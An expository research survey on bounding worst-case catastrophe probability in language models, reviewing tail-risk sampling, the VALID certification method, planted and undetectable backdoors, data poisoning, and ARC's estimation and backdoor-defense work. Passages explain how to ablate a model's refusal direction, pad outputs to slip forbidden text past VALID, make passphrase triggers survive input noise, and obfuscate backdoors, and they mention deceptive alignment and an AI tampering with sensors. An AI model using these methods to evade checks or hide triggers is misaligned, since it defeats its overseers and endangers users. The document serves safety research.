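Sampling many answers to a real prompt gives an estimate of r(x). *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 answers from each of five open models to each of 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak text added. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when sampled. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A test of the deterministic version therefore gives r(x) = 0 for many prompts on which the sampled version sometimes fails.

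Taking 10,000 samples for every prompt requires a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, drawing the answers from an altered, less safe copy of the model. They compare the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts to find a direction associated with refusing, and partly remove that direction while the copy generates text. To keep the copy close to the original, they may mix the two models' next-token probabilities or switch to the original after the first few tokens. They tune these settings on a tenth of the requests.

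The estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough for probabilities near 10⁻⁴, where 500 ordinary samples would contain a harmful answer only 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 5% of the time. Estimates below 10⁻⁴ can be checked against little, because the reference values came from 10,000 samples and the comparison left out requests with no observed failures. One estimate for Phi-4 is 5.0 × 10⁻¹², which the experiment cannot confirm. If the altered copy rarely produces some type of harmful answer that the original can give, a small sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low.

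The wording of a request can greatly change the probability of failure. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated failure probability was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst paraphrase. Direct sampling supports the general pattern. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer within 100 attempts to 11% of the originals and 61% of the worst paraphrases. If the estimate of 0.19 is right, Phi-4's worst-case failure probability over all distributions is at least 0.19, which is 190,000 times our tolerance.

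They also predict the worst prompt among n future ones. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with r(x) at most τ, the chance that at least one of n independent prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases and predicted the worst cases among the rest fairly accurately. However, they split the paraphrases at random, so almost every request had some in both groups, and the prompts in the second group were not very new.

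This prediction, like the bound for an attacker who draws N random prompts, covers only prompts drawn from one distribution, and it does not bound how bad the worst possible prompt can be.

### A ceiling that does not depend on the prompt

Searching for bad prompts can only raise a lower limit on R(U). *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) gets an upper limit that holds for every prompt by comparing each output with a model that never sees the prompt. The method, VALID, is meant for chatbots with a narrow purpose, such as answering medical questions. It uses a capable general model L and a small guide model G trained only on text from the intended domain.

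When a prompt x arrives, L proposes an output y of N tokens. The system returns y only if

log₂( L(y|x) / G(y) ) ≤ kN,

where L(y|x) is the probability that L gives y on this prompt, G(y) is the probability that G gives the same text without a prompt, and k is a threshold per token. If y fails the test, L proposes another output. After T failures the system declines to answer.

The ceiling follows in two steps. If y fails the test for a given prompt, the system never returns it on that prompt. If y passes, then L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y), and L(y|x) is also the probability that L proposes y in a single attempt. With at most T attempts, the probability M(y|x) that the whole system returns y satisfies

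M(y|x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

The right side does not depend on the prompt, so the ceiling holds even for prompts nobody has thought of. The ceiling resembles the earlier cap on the density ratio, except that it limits how much more likely an output can be than under G, rather than how much more likely an input can be than under P.

Emde and colleagues illustrate the test with a model L that gives each token of an answer a probability of 0.1, while G gives each token 0.05 if the text is in the domain and 0.01 if it is not. The log ratio per token is log₂ 2 = 1 in the domain and log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 outside it, so a threshold of k = 2 accepts answers in the domain and rejects the others. With one attempt, the probability of producing a particular 20-token answer outside the domain is at most (2² × 0.01)²⁰ = 0.04²⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻²⁸.

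A prompt such as "repeat after me", followed by the forbidden text, makes L very likely to propose that text, which raises the ratio and makes the test reject it. To get a particular forbidden output through, an attacker has to find a prompt under which L is unlikely to propose it.

The method can block the catastrophic response to a secret trigger even if nobody knows the trigger. Suppose the passphrase and factorization models each answer their trigger with one fixed 20-token text to which G assigns probability 0.01 per token. These models are deterministic, so L(y|x) is 1 for any answer they give, and the test needs a higher threshold to let ordinary answers through. With k = 5 and one attempt, the ceiling for the catastrophic text is (32 × 0.01)²⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A deterministic system returns a given text with probability 0 or 1, so a ceiling below 1 means it never returns this text,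 even to someone who has the passphrase or the factor. Ordinary answers at 0.05 per token still pass. The guarantee applies to the combined system and does not show which of the underlying models is safe.

### Certificates and refusals in the experiments

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. The medical system used Llama-3-8B as L and a guide with 184 million parameters. For text outside the domain, they used questions and answers on other topics, such as geography. They set k so that the test wrongly rejected 10% of the text inside each domain. At that setting, in each of the three domains, 95% of the outside texts had ceilings below 10⁻¹⁰. In the medical test, the median ceiling was about 24 orders of magnitude below the probability that L gave the text on an ordinary prompt.

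A developer would rather start from a required ceiling and then measure how much in-domain text is wrongly rejected. With one attempt per prompt, holding every out-of-domain text in the medical test set to a ceiling of 10⁻⁵ meant wrongly rejecting 15% of the in-domain text. More attempts reduce these rejections but raise the ceiling in proportion to the number of attempts, T. A different threshold, used only to tell the two kinds of text apart, rejected 99% of the out-of-domain text and only 1% of the in-domain text.

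They also measured how much the test lowers accuracy on PubMedQA, a benchmark of questions about medical research. A question counted as correct only if L chose the right answer and the reference explanation passed the test.

| Required ceiling for each outside text | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

Even the middle row allows each outside text ten times our tolerance. The required ceilings also come from a finite test set. The formula is proven for any particular output, but a forbidden text that isn't in the test set could have a higher ceiling than any in it.

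### Harm inside the domain, and sums over many outputs

The guide G measures whether a text resembles text from the domain, not whether it is safe. A medical chatbot that recommends a lethal dose is still producing medical text. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that G may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, and that it can't detect when an answer doesn't fit the question. For example, "once a year" is a sensible answer to a question about tax reports but not to one about showering. A general-purpose assistant has no narrow domain, so its guide would have to be trained on text about most of the subjects in which a catastrophe could occur.

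A more basic gap is that each ceiling applies to only one exact output. The catastrophe probability r(x) is a sum over all catastrophic outputs, and the same harmful answer can usually be worded in many ways. Emde and colleagues note that adding up the ceilings would bound this sum, but that the forbidden set is too large to enumerate and too hard to describe precisely, so they report the largest ceiling. For example, they suggest that a system handling ten requests a second needs a ceiling of about 10⁻⁹ if its operator can accept one forbidden response a year. That is roughly right for a single forbidden text, but with 1,000 such texts, each at the ceiling, the expected number of forbidden responses would be 1,000 times as high.

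This sum can grow quickly. In the illustration above, suppose b different tokens could continue a harmful answer at each of its 20 positions, giving b²⁰ such answers. With k = 2, their ceilings add up to (0.04b)²⁰. This is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ for b = 10, exceeds our tolerance from b = 13, and reaches 1 at b = 25, where the guarantee no longer rules anything out.

Padding makes this worse, because the threshold applies to the log ratio averaged over the whole output. Suppose an attacker finds a prompt that makes L write 27 ordinary tokens from the domain and then 20 forbidden ones, choosing each token from ten equally likely options. The log ratio is 27 × 1 + 20 × 3.32 = 93.4, just under the limit of 2 × 47 = 94, so every such output passes. Each has a probability of only 10⁻⁴⁷, which is below its ceiling of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁷. But there are 10⁴⁷ of them, so their probabilities sum to 1 and the system always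 produces a catastrophic output on this prompt.

It is not known whether a real attacker could find such a prompt. Emde and colleagues discuss a related attack, in which the attacker prompts L to begin by repeating characters that happen to score highly under G. They expect this to be difficult because the attacker sees only whether an output was accepted and has no access to G.

A developer could in principle bound the sum by estimating G(F), the probability that the guide alone produces any text in the forbidden set F. If no output is longer than N tokens, adding up the ceilings gives, for every prompt x,

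r(x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(F).

The right side doesn't depend on the attacker or the trigger, so one estimate under a known distribution would cover every prompt. But the required probability is extremely small. For 47 tokens, one attempt and k = 2, the factor is 2⁹⁴ ≈ 2.0 × 10²⁸, so G(F) would have to be below 10⁻⁶/(2.0 × 10²⁸) ≈ 5 × 10⁻³⁵ to meet our tolerance.

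## Can a family include every trigger and still separate safe from unsafe models?

No family so far covers every trigger and also gives a value that a developer could compute and a useful model could pass. The following is an argument that none can.

1. Someone who knows a trigger can make it occur at some rate w, measured as a share of all prompts.
2. The evaluator who tests the model doesn't know the trigger, so the family must allow the rate w for every candidate input.
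3. The robust catastrophe probability is then at least w whenever any candidate is catastrophic.
4. If w exceeds the tolerance, a model can pass only if none of the candidates is catastrophic, so the bound has become a test of whether a catastrophic input exists.
5. That test is intractable in general, and useful models may fail it.

### Knowing a trigger and using it

A catastrophe by definition must never happen, so a known trigger is dangerous even if attackers can't use it often. At a billion prompts a day, they would have to send it more than 1,000 times a day to push w above our tolerance, and a limit on each account would make that harder, but even one success is too many. Some triggers also need no attacker. For the model that waits for 2032, w will rise to nearly 1 when that year arrives.

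The operator could instead alter each prompt slightly so that triggers stop working. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) analyses a defence that adds random noise to the input and averages the model's answers. This stops triggers that change an input much less than the noise does, but an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that tolerates it. In our example, suppose the operator replaces each token with a random one with probability 0.1. An exact passphrase survives with probability 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%. If the model accepts any slot with at least 15 of the 20 correct tokens, a typed passphrase works about 99% of the time, while the nominal catastrophe probability is still about 5 × 10⁻⁶⁷.

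The requirement that the family allow every candidate is easier to dispute, because an evaluator usually knows something about likely triggers. The evaluator could allow only leaked strings, programs of limited length or small edits to ordinary text. This works if attackers use only those triggers, but someone who plants a backdoor after learning the rule can choose a trigger outside it. Keeping the rule secret helps little against a random passphrase, because even a list of a trillion strings would include it with probability only 10¹²/(9.5 × 10⁹³) ≈ 10⁻⁸².

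A single distribution can't give every candidate enough weight either, because at most a million strings can each have a probability of one in a million. A family avoids this limit because each of its distributions can assign a higher probability to a different string.

### Four families that admit the same attack

If z is a catastrophic input and some member Q of the family produces z at rate w, then Q(A) is at least w, and so is R(U). R(U) could still exceed w by different amounts for different models, which might separate safe models from unsafe ones. We test this in the table with our own figures. Each family is just wide enough for the passphrase to appear in one prompt in 1,000, so w = 10⁻³. Depending on the family, this means a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.2085 nats, a density-ratio cap of 9.5 × 10⁹⁰, a contaminated share of 0.001, or an average of 0.02 changed tokens per prompt.

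| Model | Kullback–Leibler | Density ratio | Contamination | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accident | 1.4 × 10⁻² | 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 4 × 10⁻³ |
| Passphrase | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| Factorization | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻²¹⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

In the first three columns, the accident model's value is at least as high as the passphrase model's. In the last column, the order depends on the five changes we assumed for the accident model. Assuming fifty instead would reverse it. Either way, the excess over w doesn't show whether anybody planted the failure.

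Only the contamination family already allows a factor of RSA-2048 in one prompt in 1,000. The other three have to grow:

- The Kullback–Leibler radius becomes 10⁻³ × ln(10⁻³/(1.1 × 10⁻³⁰⁸)) − 0.001 ≈ 0.70 nats, which gives the accident model 4.2% and the passphrase model 0.33%.
- The density-ratio cap becomes about 9 × 10³⁰⁴, which gives both models 1.
- The edit budget becomes 103/1,000 = 0.103 changes per prompt, which gives the accident model 0.103/5 ≈ 2.1% and the passphrase model 0.103/20 ≈ 0.5%.

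All three unsafe models now have values of at least w in every family, and only the clean model passes.

The requirement is slightly weaker for a model that samples its outputs. If the model fails on prompt z with probability r(z), the attack produces catastrophes at a rate of w · r(z). With w = 10⁻³, passing requires r(z) to be at most 10⁻³ for every candidate z, so the evaluator still has to account for every candidate. An upper bound on R(U) that is easier to compute wouldn't avoid this, because any valid bound below the tolerance would prove that a deterministic model has no catastrophic candidate.

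### How hard the existence test is

ARC illustrates the difficulty with 3-SAT, a standard hard problem about logical formulas. Each formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins up to three variables or negated variables with "or". For example, the formula

(x₁ or not x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and (x₂ or not x₄ or x₅)

is true for 20 of the 32 ways to set its five variables. 3-SAT asks whether any setting makes a given formula true. Imagine a model that reads its prompt as a setting of the variables and acts catastrophically exactly when a formula F is true. To decide whether this model has a catastrophic input, the evaluator has to solve 3-SAT for F, and most researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can do so for every formula. Finding p means counting the settings that make F true, and researchers expect even a good approximation to be out of reach in general.

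Worst-case hardness need not apply to the networks that developers train, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can build a hard case on purpose. In their setting, a malicious trainer delivers a classifier and keeps a secret key, which lets the trainer change the classifier's answer on any input by altering that input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time test can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one.

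Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The classifier treats part of each input as a signed message and changes its answer if the signature is valid. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. This is true even for someone who can read the classifier's code, although they might notice the signature check, which is not hidden.

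The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer of random weights. The trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For networks with cosine activations, detecting the backdoor would require solving lattice problems that underlie post-quantum cryptography. For ReLU networks, the construction assumes that it is hard to find a hidden direction with few nonzero entries in noisy data (sparse principal component analysis).

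These results limit any robust bound. Suppose an efficient evaluator could compute R(U) for a family that allows every input at rate w. It would return 0 for an honest network with no catastrophic input and at least w for the backdoored version. It could then tell the two apart, which contradicts the assumption. An efficient evaluator that never underestimates would therefore have to reject both networks. However, developers usually train all of a network's layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the second backdoor can survive further training. That backdoor is also easy to copy, because the trainer activates it by adding the key to the input, and anyone who sees the input before and after can recover the key.

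Attackers who can only corrupt training data have less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attackers whose secret rule for recognizing triggers enters training only through the labels of examples. If training on those examples installs the rule in a model, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and get a copy of the rule about as accurate as the backdoor itself. An attacker therefore can't install a rule this way if it is too hard to learn. Kaneko tested two rules with secret keys on four language models of seven to nine billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the key was a single secret position, and both stayed at chance when recovering the key meant solving a cryptographic problem.

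The result weakens the claim that the problem is intractable for poisoned data, but the defender needs examples of working triggers. For the passphrase model, one example would already reveal the passphrase. The proof covers reconstructing a rule, not detecting whether a model has a backdoor, and it excludes attackers who edit weights or control the training randomness.

Even an evaluator with unlimited computing power might have to reject every useful model, since a capable model probably has some catastrophic input. The theorem of Wolf and colleagues gives one reason to expect such inputs. A stricter definition of catastrophe would avoid some accidental failures but would also miss real ones. A developer may do better to build a system that is easy to check than to analyse an arbitrary network. VALID, for example, tests each output.

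### A trigger that nobody has yet

The factorization model is harder to handle than the passphrase model because, as far as anyone knows, nobody has its trigger. An investigator might find a passphrase in the attacker's files, but even the attacker doesn't have the factors of RSA-2048. Matolcsi's essay *Low Probability Estimation* uses this example to object to testing models on constructed distributions. Any distribution a developer constructs beforehand will give the correct factors an astronomically small probability, so even a perfect estimator would return a number that small. Matolcsi expects training against that estimate to be "lost in the noise".

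Training on the logarithm of the estimate wouldn't solve this. If the model also fails by accident on one prompt in 10²⁰, the planted trigger contributes only about 10⁻²⁸⁸ of the total failure probability, so removing the trigger has almost no effect on the logarithm.

Matolcsi says ARC acknowledges the problem, but he thinks nobody has proposed a solution yet. He notes that mechanistic anomaly detection, another ARC project, doesn't have this particular problem. That project aims to tell whether an output looks good because it is good or because the model selected it to look good.

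### Describing inputs that nobody can produce

One possible reply is to describe the trigger without producing it. In his talk *Low Probability Estimation*, Hilton suggested that a red team could specify a distribution implicitly, for example as "the distribution of inputs that hash to a long string of zeros". Nobody can efficiently find such an input, but an estimator that works from the model's structure might not need one.

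For the factorization model, the team could specify P restricted to prompts whose number is a prime factor of RSA-2048, which makes the catastrophe probability 1. An estimator could determine this without factoring anything if it detected that the description and the model's internal check impose the same condition. Matolcsi's claim that every constructed distribution gives the factors a negligible probability therefore doesn't hold for implicit descriptions, although the team still has to think of the right condition.

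A mixture over many conditions would reduce the need to guess. Suppose the team has a library of public puzzles and can write each condition in 50 bits. There are then at most 2⁵⁰ conditions, and a model's catastrophe probability under the equal-weight mixture has to be below 10⁻⁶/2⁵⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻²². The corresponding limit for programs that print the factors was 5.6 × 10⁻³¹⁵.

As with any red-team description, the mixture must leave out the condition "this prompt makes the model fail". But for the factorization model, that condition selects exactly the same prompts as the factoring condition. The team therefore can't decide which conditions to allow by looking only at the inputs each condition selects. It also has to consider whether someone could have arrived at the condition without already knowing the model's failure.

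Finding the check inside the model is a separate difficulty. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s matching sampling principle is a conjecture that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, some algorithm that uses the structure behind the quantity can estimate it at least as well. Hilton cautioned that the algorithm may need "advice" that points out the structure, and gave backdoors as the classic example. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes an explanation in a formal language, which could be as large as the network and incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use this explanation to estimate the catastrophe probability. An attacker could write such an explanation of a planted backdoor but has no reason to, so the developer would need another way to get one.

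### Using what the model knows

Another reply draws on ARC's hope of understanding the input distribution as well as the model does. ARC gives the example of a model that picks a cryptographic puzzle because it predicts that somebody will solve it. The estimate should take that prediction into account. If the model assigns a 30% chance to a solution appearing in a future prompt, an estimator with access to that figure would put the risk of a catastrophe at about 30%, however small the trigger's probability is under P.

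Matolcsi objects that this brings back an older ARC problem, eliciting latent knowledge, which is about extracting what a model believes when it may not report it truthfully. He sees no real difference between extracting the model's probability for its coup signal and extracting its belief about the colour of a ball. He also doubts that methods for following distributions through a network would help to find the relevant information, because it is in the single run where the model makes its plan.

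The charge seems right for beliefs that a model represents explicitly, and ARC calls the two problems very closely related. The reply therefore depends on a problem that is still open. ARC hopes that better estimation could also help with that problem. In its standard example, an AI system guards a diamond and could tamper with the sensors so that the diamond seems safe after a theft. Even if a detector caught only one tampering attempt in a trillion, a good estimator could measure the rate of detectable tampering, and training could reduce it.

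Having all the information in the model wouldn't help with every planted backdoor. Our factorization model only has to divide one number by another to detect its trigger. The attacker might have forecast when someone will publish the factors, but the model doesn't need that forecast, so there may be no belief to extract from it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) continues to work on this programme. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to build an adversarially robust estimator of how often a model will cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Mechanistic anomaly detection is an optional part of that plan. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director says its main focus for the next six months will be finding mechanistic explanations of network behaviour and using them to detect and address misalignment.

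### Best guesses in place of proofs

ARC also proposes replacing proofs with reasonable guesses. In 3-SAT, a clause with three different variables is false for one of their eight settings, so a random setting makes it true with probability 7/8. If the clauses were independent, a formula with C clauses would be true with probability (7/8)ᶜ. For the three-clause formula above, this gives 0.67, close to the true value of 0.625.

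Using more of a formula's structure can improve the guess. Suppose one variable appears in 20 clauses and is never negated. Setting it to true makes all 20 clauses true, which the simple guess doesn't account for. By our calculation, including this effect multiplies the guess by ((8/7)²⁰ + (6/7)²⁰)/2 ≈ 7.2.

The simple guess is right on average over random formulas, but it can be far off for a particular one. With 100 variables and 600 clauses, the guess is (7/8)⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵. Multiplying by the 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings gives an average of 0.00002 settings that make a random formula true, so nearly all such formulas are false under every setting. If an attacker picks a setting first and then chooses clauses that it makes true, the formula is true with probability at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7.9 × 10⁻³¹, about 50,000 times the guess. ARC accepts that the guess fails for formulas selected this way.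 For neural networks, it hopes to start with an estimate that treats the network as random, then gradually add all the information that training used to produce the network.

Another of ARC's examples shows the limits of this approach for robust bounds. A function on N inputs is equally likely to be 0 everywhere or 1 on exactly one input, and nobody can efficiently tell which. A reasonable guess for p is 1/(2N). For a family that allows every input at rate w, the same reasoning gives a guess of about w/2 for R(U), because R(U) is about w in one case and 0 in the other. With w = 10⁻³, the safe and unsafe functions both get 5 × 10⁻⁴ and both fail. The guess correctly reflects the evaluator's uncertainty, but it doesn't separate the two functions. To do that, the evaluator needs evidence about how each was made.

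The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has recently made progress mainly on networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a sampling-free method that estimates the expected loss of wide, untrained networks substantially more efficiently than random sampling. The paper suggests that further work could make training more efficient when rare events dominate the loss. A later ARC post reports relatively general methods for problems that can be written as averages of random products. Treating the weights as random is correct for untrained networks, but Hilton expects trained models to be much harder because an estimator has to find and use their structure, which includes any planted trigger.

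### Triggers drawn at random

The existence test becomes unnecessary if the attacker can't choose the trigger and the defender only has to recognize it when it arrives. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu study this case as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution D and an ordinary function f that outputs 0 or 1.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger.
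3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that differs from f on the trigger but on at most a share ε of inputs from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to tell which pair it is.

A monitor on a deployed model would be in a similar position to the defender. It wouldn't have to factor RSA-2048, because anyone using the trigger has to include a factor in the prompt.

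The trigger must be drawn at random. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that an attacker who could choose the trigger would find two functions that match on most inputs, then pick as the trigger an input where they differ. Either function could be the original, so in general the defender could do no better than guess.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's chance of error is at most roughly ε times the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. The defender learns a new function from a small sample of the given function's outputs and uses it to predict the output on the suspect input. The sample is unlikely to include an input that the backdoor changed, so the prediction tends to match f. The defender repeats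 this with new samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions.

For the passphrase model, ε is about 10⁻⁹⁴, so even a VC dimension of 10³⁰ gives an error of about 10⁻⁶⁴. If we treat the accident model as a backdoored function too, its ε of 10⁻⁹ makes the guarantee useless once the VC dimension reaches about 10⁹. The planted trigger is easier to detect here than the accidental failure because it is rarer.

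The exact version of this defence takes exponential time. Efficient defences exist for every class of functions that an algorithm can efficiently learn from examples, and for decision trees of limited size when inputs are uniform. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, and the defender only has to count the checks it makes before giving an output. A sufficiently rare trigger must follow a long path in either the original or the backdoored tree, and random inputs seldom follow long paths in the original.

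No efficient defence exists for polynomial-size circuits in general, assuming one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Such obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. An attacker can take a scrambled pseudorandom function and flip its output on the trigger. Looking for unusual internal activity can also fail. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that differs from the original on only one input. On random inputs, each combination of values at each of its gates still occurs at least one-eighth of the time.

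Christiano and his co-authors think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction, though a trained model could be obfuscated in a looser sense. A developer also has the training data and a record of the training process, unlike the defender in the game. The main limitation is still that the game draws the trigger at random. A deceptive model's trigger is not random, and neither is the factorization trigger, which is determined by a public number. Christiano and his co-authors find defences based on learning unsatisfying for deceptive alignment, because a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive model. They see more promise in detecting the mechanism a model uses to conclude that it is in training, but they have few examples of defences that work this way.
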